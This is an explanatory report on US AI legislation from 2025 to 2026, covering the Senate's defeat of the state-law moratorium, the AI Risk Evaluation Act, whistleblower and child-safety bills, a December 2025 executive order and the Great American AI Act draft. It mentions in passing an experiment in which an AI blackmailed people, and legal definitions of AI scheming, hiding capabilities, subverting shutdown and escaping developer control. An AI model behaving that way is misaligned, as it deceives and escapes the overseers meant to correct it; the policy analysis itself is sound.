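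That estimate is rough, and the opposition may have been growing. Davis said at the time that there were more than three opponents. But both sides thought the outcome had been close. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily", though he had an interest in saying so. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, had no such interest, and he also said that hours earlier the moratorium had looked like it might survive.

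Once Cruz had lost, his allies could not save the provision by voting for it, and doing so would have put them on record against their own state officials and the parents who had written to Congress. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Cruz's own state, had urged him to oppose the moratorium a day earlier, according to The Dallas Express. Cruz asked the Senate to remove the provision, Politico reported. "Many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter," he said, as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. They had to vote, but the almost unanimous result did not show which of them had supported him. Republican leaders also needed nearly all their members' votes for the budget bill and had no reason to prolong a fight that divided them.

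Tillis's vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* says he was voting against all amendments on principle, which is not quite accurate, because the Senate's log shows that every Republican, including Tillis, voted that night to waive a budget rule for an amendment about teachers. But he opposed the whole budget bill and had just announced he would not run again, so he could vote as he liked.

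The senators voted to remove a condition on $500 million in grants, not the ban that the House had passed. Morgan and Shepardson describe the condition as a ten-year moratorium, but Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) says its final form lasted five years. A senator who wanted Congress to override state AI laws could still have disliked this way of doing it.

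The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, similarly attributes the defeat to the way Cruz had to write the provision for reconciliation, not to nearly all senators opposing a ban on state AI laws. It is right about the senators, and the budget rules did produce an awkward provision that threatened broadband money. But the budget bill was still the moratorium's best chance, because outside reconciliation it would have needed 60 votes, including at least seven Democrats.

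The vote made preemption look less popular than it was. Guthrie promised to keep working on it, the White House's AI Action Plan three weeks later turned to federal funding as another way to limit state AI laws, and congressional Republicans began trying again in November.

### Catastrophic risk in the debate

Some opponents did point to the dangers of advanced AI. In a New York Times article on June 5, Amodei cited the blackmail experiment that Clark would describe to the China committee later that month. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* quotes him as writing that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year moratorium. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025), he wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard for AI companies instead. This put Anthropic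 on the opposite side from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

The senators who led the opposition mostly talked about issues other than AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. Before the vote, Cantwell published *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* through the Senate Commerce Committee, with a long list of state laws at risk. The list covers election deepfakes, rent-setting software, children's chatbots and robocall laws going back to 1981, but includes no law against AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. This is partly because states had hardly any such laws. Newsom had vetoed California's bill, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act. But Cantwell listed other proposals that were not yet law, including three on chatbots. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, paid more attention to the RAISE Act than she did.

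The compromise is better evidence of what Republican opponents cared about. Cruz offered Blackburn exemptions for laws on child safety and artists' voices, but none for laws on frontier models. She accepted the deal on Sunday and abandoned it on Monday because she doubted it would protect children and artists. If the exemptions had been strong enough, the Senate might well have passed a five-year freeze on frontier safety laws in every state that took the money.

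People concerned about severe harm still affected the outcome. LawAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation both work on risks from advanced AI, but their objections to the compromise at this stage concerned the ELVIS Act and children's safety. These were good arguments in themselves and also the ones most likely to persuade Blackburn. LawAI published its analysis within hours of the deal, early enough for advocacy groups to use it before the vote. It is hard to say whether the analysis changed her mind, because Bannon, Davis and several governors were also pressing her.

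One safety argument reached a wider audience in a milder form. Nobody could know what AI would be able to do in 2035, so a decade without new state rules looked reckless even to people who did not expect a catastrophe. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reported that critics considered such a long pause premature because the technology was so uncertain. After the vote, Greene wrote that federalism was preserved and "humans are safe for now".

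Republicans, whose votes decided the matter, opposed the moratorium mainly out of concern for child safety and states' rights. Fear of catastrophe mattered mainly because it brought Anthropic and a few capable advocacy groups into the coalition. They gained a good deal from the vote, which left states free to regulate frontier models. California and New York both passed transparency laws for frontier developers in 2025, with Anthropic's support, as Amodei later recalled.

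## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the other safety bills of 2025

The federal government still had no power of its own to regulate frontier models. On September 29, 2025, three months after the Senate voted against the moratorium, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had run the Oversight of AI hearings together, introduced a bill to create that power. S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require developers of the largest models to let the Department of Energy test those models.

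The bill defines loss of control and superintelligence at length, but its sponsors promoted it mostly on other grounds. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, neither senator mentioned either. Hawley spoke of national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal spoke of infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties.

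### What the bill covers

The bill applies to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Biden's order used the same number but set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hawley and Blumenthal left out that lower threshold. The Energy secretary could propose a different definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

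The developer of such a system is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" it for commercial use. A company that has taken steps to start training one also counts as a developer. A start-up that heavily modified another company's open-weight model could therefore have the same duties as the company that trained the original.

The Energy Department would have to measure how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, scheming, the risk that an adversary will turn the system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", as well as attempts at any of these. Such an erosion is much harder to test for in a laboratory than the other harms.

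The bill gives seven descriptions of a loss-of-control scenario, and a system has to fit only one. Some match what Bengio and Russell had warned about, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or pursuing goals that the designers did not intend. Others are far too broad. One covers a system that acts contrary to its operator's instructions, which would include a customer-service chatbot that replied in French after its operator told it to use only English. The bill defines scheming more narrowly, as deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding capabilities or trying to get around oversight.

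The definition of artificial superintelligence is narrower still. A system must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them. It must work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and potentially be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

These definitions determine what the department would study and don't trigger penalties, so their looseness matters less than it would in a criminal law, but it could still spoil the results. If every disobeyed instruction is a loss of control, a report on how often this happens will mostly count trivial errors, unless the department sorts them by severity.

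### From training to release

The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Suppose the program is running and an imaginary company, Acme, plans a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train. On a cluster performing 10^20 operations per second, training would take about five weeks, and the model would pass the threshold on the twelfth day. Acme would probably be subject to the law before then, because a company becomes a developer under the bill once it takes steps to start a training run.

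Acme would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the Energy secretary whatever materials the program needed. These could include the model's code, its training data, its weights, the software that runs it, and details of its architecture and training. The bill has no exception for trade secrets.

The department's testers would then try to make the model misbehave. They would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers, and their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) they expected in the real world. Some of the testing would be classified. Independent third parties would also assess the model where feasible. Acme would get a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain them.

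Acme could apparently still release the model even if the report concluded that it was good at helping people make biological weapons. The bill bars a company from deploying a model unless the company has met its two duties, and neither duty requires the model to pass a test. Some news coverage got this wrong. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not go on sale until it met "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* described a system of "testing and approval before deployment", but the bill does not mention approval.

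In practice, the secretary might still be able to delay a release, because the bill does not define participation or limit how long testing can take. The department could tell Acme that its participation was incomplete until the tests were over, or keep asking for more materials. Acme would then have to release the model at its own risk or ask a court to decide.

The bill bars developers from releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to an untested model outside their custody, including by publishing its weights. It does not cover internal use, so a developer could use an untested model to write code or run research for months. This is a serious gap in a bill about loss of control, because a model could subvert its developer's oversight before any customer had used it.

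Now suppose that Acme refuses to hand over the weights and releases the model anyway, then complies 30 days later. The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, so Acme would owe at least $30 million. It might owe twice that, because withholding the weights and releasing the model violate separate subsections, and the bill does not specify whether the fines add up. The bill also does not specify who would set the amount.

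Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* considered the fine high enough to stop even the largest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. This is doubtful at the minimum rate. A full year of violations would cost $365 million, less than a thousandth of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for the Stargate project. A month's lead over a competitor could easily be worth more than the roughly $30 million in minimum fines for that month. But the bill sets no maximum, so a company could not be sure of paying only the minimum.

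The bar on deployment also has no starting date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, when there might not yet be a program to participate in. Read literally, the bill could stop every release of a covered model for up to 90 days. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, and a one-line amendment would fix it.

### The plan for permanent oversight

The testing was meant to prepare for a later law. The Energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, based on the test results, within 360 days of enactment and at least once a year after that. If the department took its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have about nine months to collect evidence for the first recommendation.

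The recommendation would have to cover standards, certification and licensing, and whether the work needed a new office, a new agency or more money. It would also have to include proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The secretary would report whether the tested systems could replicate themselves, scheme or automate AI development, and whether they might escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence.

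Under the most controversial clause, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The magazine Reason called this ominous. But the clause gives the government no power to take over a company, and Congress would have to pass another law to use any of the options. The word "nationalization" is still remarkable in a bill that a Republican senator introduced two months after his party's White House published the AI Action Plan.

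The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Why the Energy Department?

The government already had a body for testing frontier models, CAISI in the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal did not explain in their announcement why they passed it over.

The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons and own some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its staff are used to classified work, whereas Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. Biden's order had already given the department a role in testing models for weapons risks. In April 2025, David Turk, its former deputy secretary, had recommended the laboratories for similar work.

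CAISI would also have been an awkward choice for a compulsory program. It worked by voluntary agreement, and part of its job was to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Companies that willingly shared their models with CAISI might have become more guarded if it could also have them fined.

Choosing the Energy Department had drawbacks. The department would have had to build a staff for work that CAISI already did, and two federal programs would have tested the same models. Biometric Update expected civil liberties groups and industry to question why an energy agency, rather than a new independent commission, should control what goes on the market. The program would also have been no more independent of the president than one in the Commerce Department, since the president can dismiss either secretary.

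The sponsors may also have hoped to keep the bill away from Ted Cruz, but the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which he chaired.

### What remained of the 2023 framework

The bill kept one main idea from the outline the same two senators had published two years earlier, that developers of the most advanced models should have to deal with a federal overseer before release. It also kept a role for outside testers. Licensing remained only as a subject for the Energy secretary's recommendations. A program in a cabinet department replaced the independent oversight body, which would have had strict rules on conflicts of interest. The bill dropped the duty to report incidents.

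Much of the rest of the framework went into separate bills. In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which covers the consumer data and copyrighted works that companies use to train AI. Hawley joined Richard Durbin on a liability bill and Blumenthal on a bill about children and chatbots. Hawley also introduced his own bill to cut off trade in AI technology with China, which went well beyond the framework's export controls. Splitting up the framework made sense because a senator could then support lawsuits over chatbots without accepting federal testing of frontier models.

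By 2025 the sponsors had added a compute threshold, definitions of scheming and superintelligence, and government access to model weights. These additions mostly addressed severe harm, which the 2023 framework had barely covered. They brought the sponsors closer to Bengio and Russell's testimony while the White House and most Republican committee chairs were moving away from it.

### Objections and replies

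Dean Ball, who had drafted much of the AI Action Plan before leaving the White House, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. The magazine itself warned that companies would spend time "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of keeping America ahead. *Review* (2025), a post on the industrial security blog Chemical Facility Security News, made the argument more carefully. It acknowledged that the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory authority as such, but argued that compulsory disclosure with heavy fines amounts to regulation in practice and that the program would certainly develop into active regulation.

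The sponsors could reply that the bill never lets the secretary reject a model, and that Congress would have to vote before the program turned into anything more. That answers Ball's word "veto" well but doesn't address delay. Chemical Facility Security News noted that the bill provides no new money. With several companies each releasing a few models a year, a program without funding, deadlines or staff would probably develop a backlog. If Clark was right that the best Chinese models were about six months behind, a three-month wait would use up half of the American lead.

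Redrafting the bill could fix most of this. Letting a company release its model after, say, 45 days of testing would remove most of the risk of delay and still give the government its data. Congress would also have to fund enough testers to meet that limit. Someone who thinks a dangerous model should never go on sale would dislike the limit, but the bill as written would not stop that model either.

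Another objection is that handing over weights and code creates a security risk. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. If every leading American company sent its weights to one department, a foreign intelligence service could get them all by breaking into one place. The bill sets no rules for how the department should store the weights or who may see them. Companies might also worry about the government holding copies of their models while it drew up options for nationalization.

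However, the department has protected nuclear weapons secrets for decades, and Saunders's testimony about OpenAI suggests that the companies' own security may not be better. The secretary also wouldn't have to take copies of the weights, because the bill says that the materials "may include" them, so testers could work on the company's premises. Requiring on-site testing in the law would be safer than leaving it to each secretary's judgment.

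Compute is harder to defend as a measure of danger. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same computation, so a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models every year. DeepSeek, for example, reported that the model underlying R1 uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a piece of text) and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a thirtieth of the threshold. An American company could have built a model like R1, with equally weak safeguards, without having to tell the Energy Department.

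A compute threshold still has practical advantages. A company can estimate its computation before training starts, and an official can check that figure much more easily than a claim about what the model can do. The threshold also spares small companies, at least those that train their own models. The secretary could do little more than suggest a new definition, because Congress and the president would have to approve it in the same way as any new law, though Biometric Update thought this power would keep the threshold up to date.

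Even if Congress fixed all of this, a criticism from Daniel Ho of Stanford University would remain. According to Biometric Update, he said that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", because some risks appear only once people use a system. He wanted companies to report harmful events after release, as drug makers do. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines "adverse AI incident" in detail but does not require anyone to report one.

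The bill had some support outside Congress. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told FedScoop that if Silicon Valley was right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needed to get serious about oversight. His argument is a fair challenge to companies like OpenAI that expected AGI soon but asked for very little regulation.

### Other bills on severe harm

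Few other bills that year dealt with the same dangers. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills, had about 90 entries in its February 2026 edition, most from 2025. By a generous count, five of the bills were mainly about severe harm from advanced AI, and two more would have improved the testing of AI in general. Only Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have made developers submit frontier models to the government.

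The table lists these seven bills, followed by the main bills on children and liability, and Cruz's SANDBOX Act. For bills without a recorded vote, it gives the latest date on which that was still true.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main duty | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Frontier developers take part in federal testing before release | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025; sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
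| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Grassley (R), Coons (D); Obernolte (R) in the House | Employers may not punish workers who report AI dangers | Sponsors offered a similar text as a defense bill amendment, June 2026 |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919, S. 3202) | LaHood (R); Young (R) and Kelly (D) in the Senate | National Security Agency writes guidance on protecting AI from theft | No floor vote by August 2026 (House bill) or February 2026 (Senate bill) |
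| Reliable AI Research Act (S. 3336) | Hassan (D), Banks (R) | Homeland Security runs prize competitions on interpretability and robustness | No floor vote by February 2026 |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736) | Pfluger (R) | Homeland Security assesses terrorists' use of generative AI every year | Passed the House, November 19, 2025 |
| TEST AI Act (S. 1633) | Luján (D) | NIST runs a pilot program to develop ways of measuring AI systems | No floor vote by February 2026 |
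| VET AI Act (S. 2615) | Hickenlooper (D) | NIST writes voluntary guidelines for internal and outside checks on AI | No floor vote by February 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Developers and deployers are liable for harm their systems cause | No floor vote by August 2026 |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Chatbots verify users' ages and make certain disclosures | No floor vote by August 2026 |
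| CHAT Act (S. 2714) | Husted (R) | Chatbots verify users' ages and protect minors | No floor vote by August 2026 |
| SAFE BOTs Act (H.R. 6489) | Houchin (R) | Chatbots tell minors that they are talking to AI | Passed the House as part of the KIDS Act, June 29, 2026 |
| RISE Act (S. 2081) | Lummis (R) | Developers who meet set conditions get immunity from lawsuits | No floor vote by August 2026 |
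| SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) | Cruz (R) | White House science office sets up a program to relax federal rules for AI | No floor vote by February 2026 |

Steptoe lists each bill as introduced, passed by a chamber or signed into law, so a bill listed as "introduced" may already have cleared committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the summer of 2026 without reaching the House floor. Congress can also enact a bill's contents as part of another bill, which the original bill's status may not show.

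The terrorism bill was the only one of the seven to pass a chamber as a standalone bill. It must have helped that the bill requires an annual report from a government department and nothing from AI companies. But that cannot fully explain its passage, because the bills on security guidance, research prizes and NIST testing would not have put duties on companies either.

Several of these bills were close to the administration's policy, since the AI Action Plan had also covered interpretability, robustness and model theft. Todd Young's security bill with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would have produced only guidance, which companies could have ignored.

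### Protection for whistleblowers

The whistleblower bill went further. It came directly out of testimony in September 2024, when Saunders and Toner both asked for such protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, Saunders's colleague at OpenAI, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

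Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, a day after a House committee voted to keep the moratorium on state laws. According to its official record, three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, including Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. Jay Obernolte, a leading supporter of the moratorium, sponsored the House version. His support suggests that someone could oppose state regulation of AI without wanting AI companies to keep their secrets.

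Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector workers who report that their employer broke the law, which is little help when no law covers the danger. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would also protect workers who report a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or who report security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. It would protect them even if they were mistaken, as long as their belief was reasonable.

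An employee punished by a company would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. Companies could not use contracts to make employees give up these rights or to force disputes into private arbitration.

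Grassley's bill sets a much lower standard of danger than SB 53, the transparency law California passed in 2025. Sayidali and colleagues point out that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who thought a model could help someone poison a town's water might not know whether it would kill 20 people or 200, and protection under Grassley's bill would not depend on the number.

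The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. Kokotajlo could have used it to talk to a Senate committee, but it would not have protected the public warning he wanted to be free to give. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identify two more gaps, in protection for outside evaluators who test frontier models under contract and for employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap exists because the only violations of law the bill covers are federal ones. This omission was significant because the main safety laws for frontier developers in 2025 were in California and New York.

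The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education and labor. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, to support it. In June 2026, Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons offered an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also praised it for extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors.

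### Children and lawsuits

Congress made more progress on protecting children. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reported that lawmakers had advanced measures on national defense and children's online safety but made little progress on AI legislation in general. Steptoe lists only one AI bill as signed into law in this Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act, which Cruz sponsored in the Senate, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. In June 2026, the House passed Guthrie's KIDS Act, which included rules on what chatbots must tell minors.

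The child safety bills were easier to argue for than a bill on loss of control. Parents could tell a committee what had happened to their children, while Clark could only describe an experiment with a fictional company. The remedies, such as checking a user's age, were also easier to explain than a classified test of a model's tendency to scheme. But age checks do not stop an adult from using a model to make a weapon, so progress on these bills did not address severe harm.

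Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in the same week as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. Developers would owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which the magazine Reason reports would include emotional distress. Reason said it was unclear whether AI companies already had such a duty, and that lawsuits by the Garcia and Raine families, whose parents had testified that September, might settle the question.

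In principle, the victims of an AI-assisted attack could use the same law. They would have to show that the developer's carelessness was a proximate cause of their injuries, which is difficult when a criminal chose to use the model that way. Their losses could also exceed everything the company owned. The company then could not compensate them fully, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the attack. Liability therefore suits common harms of limited size, such as those from chatbots, while tests before release are better suited to rare disasters.

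Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite approach in the RISE Act, which would give developers immunity from civil lawsuits if they met certain conditions. A year later, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley was planning another liability bill, for attacks by AI agents, and that his support for liability put him at odds with much of his party.

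### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Cruz had published his own plan for AI that September, less than three months after he lost the fight over state laws. BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) describes the SANDBOX Act as the first bill to come out of it. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time without following some of the usual rules. Under Cruz's bill, the White House science office would run one for AI across the federal government, and companies could apply for relief from federal rules for two years at a time. French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, and Mike Rounds had a similar bill for financial services alone.

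A sandbox can be useful where old rules fit a new product badly. A rule that assumes a human will make each decision might block an AI system that makes the same decision more safely, and a trial would help regulators find out whether the system is safer. A sandbox is much less useful for frontier models, because there was no federal testing requirement to relax.

Under Cruz's bill, a company could ask for an exception to a federal rule that stood in its way, then show from experience that its product was safe. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the government to examine a model before anyone outside the company used it. Cruz's approach works well when people can notice and correct mistakes during a trial, but it works badly for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because the first failure could be the epidemic itself.

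As chairman of the Commerce Committee, Cruz could decide whether the rival bill got a hearing or a markup. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still showed the bill's referral to his committee as the last action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders that September to hold a vote on the bill.

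## Federal preemption returns with safety duties attached, November 2025 to August 2026

After the Senate deleted the moratorium 99–1, Republicans in Congress tried in late 2025 to add federal preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. The Byrd rule does not apply to that bill, so supporters could have proposed a ban directly instead of as a condition on broadband grants, but they would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The attempt failed, and on December 11 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. By summer 2026, Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's leading supporters in the House, was offering binding safety rules in return for preemption.

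### The executive order of December 11

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, because it only directs federal agencies, which are limited to the powers they already have under the Constitution or an act of Congress. In Executive Order 14365, Trump acknowledged that he needed Congress to create a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until then, he wanted his administration to restrain the "most onerous and excessive" state laws. He complained that 50 sets of rules were hard on start-ups, that some states regulated beyond their borders, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

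The attorney general had 30 days, until January 10, 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempted it, or that it was unlawful for some other reason. The preemption argument is weak against state safety laws for frontier models, because no federal regulations on the subject existed to conflict with them. The commerce argument is also uncertain, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all of the pork came from other states.

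The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Trump did not define the word, but he required the list to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The disclosure rule could matter a great deal for safety because the California and New York laws for frontier developers work mostly by making companies publish information and report incidents. Listing a law would not invalidate it but could cost the state money.

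States with listed laws would lose access to the remaining BEAD broadband money that was not needed for building networks. The Senate had deleted a condition on BEAD money five months earlier. Trump applied the new condition "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and since Congress wrote the program's terms, a state could ask a court to decide what the law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could still qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

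Trump also gave the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission 90 days from the list's publication to start considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This was the only instruction in the order that could have led directly to a federal duty on AI developers, but the commission regulates communications, and it is doubtful that its powers extend to AI models. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had until March 11 to issue a policy statement, which courts do not have to follow, explaining when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

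Finally, Trump's advisers on AI and science were to recommend legislation to Congress that would create a federal framework and preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could add other exceptions later. These exceptions applied only to the recommendation, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law and the Commerce Department could still list one.

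The exceptions did not include safety laws for frontier models. Cruz's compromise with Blackburn had also left these laws out of its exceptions. Trump wanted the national framework to protect children, copyrights and communities and to prevent censorship, but the order does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Six months later, the state safety laws were still on the books. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reported that California's transparency law had been in effect for just over five months and that Elon Musk's company xAI had published a cursory safety framework to comply with it. Illinois had passed its own safety law that included outside audits. Members of Congress who wanted to displace these laws were still drafting a bill. It is less clear whether the threat of lawsuits and lost grants discouraged other states from legislating.

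### Obernolte finds a Democrat

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill, according to Bullock, a researcher at LawAI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to do so. She wrote that her reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities, announced in April 2026. They released their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4 with the support of two more members from each party. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that they published a joint op-ed the same day, arguing that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

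In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) asked Trahan why she had accepted preemption. Trahan said she would accept it only in exchange for federal rules as strong as Congress could make them. Without them, she argued, preemption was just another moratorium, which she would not support.

### What the draft would have required

The draft has 269 pages, many of them on jobs, education and research. On safety, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) sets the usual compute threshold of 10^26 operations and counts any later fine-tuning toward the total. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above that threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

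These companies would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from the model giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The plan would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not cover.

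Every new frontier model would need a public report on its risk assessments. Developers would have 15 days to tell CAISI about a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone was in imminent danger. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could sue companies under the federal rules.

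The most original part of Obernolte and Trahan's proposal would require large frontier developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by CAISI, which would report on them twice a year. The auditor would check whether the company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. In 2023 Altman had wanted the government to license the developers instead.

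Adequate precautions by a company would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is less strict than it sounds. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $500 billion but had a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that cost $10 trillion. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so the model could pass, although few people would accept that risk. The company would also collect much of the benefit, while other people bore most of the risk.

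CAISI would gain a basis in law and up to $100 million a year for three years, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts its current budget at $15 million, so the full amount would be nearly a sevenfold increase (Trahan called it tenfold).

In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate what happened once a model was released, and enforce general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights. The preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law and expire on the same day as the federal rules on transparency and audits. Companies, however, would have up to a year to publish their plans and hire auditors. During that time, neither the states nor the federal government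 could make a company have a safety plan.

### Objections to the draft

Groups concerned with AI safety liked many of the duties but opposed the bill. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group began an advertising campaign against it in Trahan's home state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to loss of control but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

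Bullock made the most detailed case, arguing that the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed and better rules than any state could manage. Under Illinois's law, for example, AI companies choose and pay their auditors, who will be tempted to compete by being lenient. A federal agency with the power to write rules and revoke licenses could prevent this. He also thought the government needed practice regulating AI before an emergency.

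However, he concluded that the preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good. No earlier federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it was unclear how courts would interpret it, and he doubted they would confine it to the three state laws on frontier safety. A list of the laws that the draft would preempt, from Trahan's own office, supports his doubt. It includes California's requirement that developers summarize their training data and part of a California law on labeling AI-generated content, neither of which is about catastrophic risk. The draft replaced the labeling rules with voluntary standards, so on that subject it offered much the same deal that Congress had rejected in 2025.

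Bullock found two other weaknesses in the draft. It protected whistleblowers only when they reported a violation of federal law, whereas Grassley's bill also protects those who report dangers that aren't illegal. It was also unclear what would happen to a company that hired an auditor, opened its files and then ignored the auditor's advice. Trahan's office indicated it might fix both problems.

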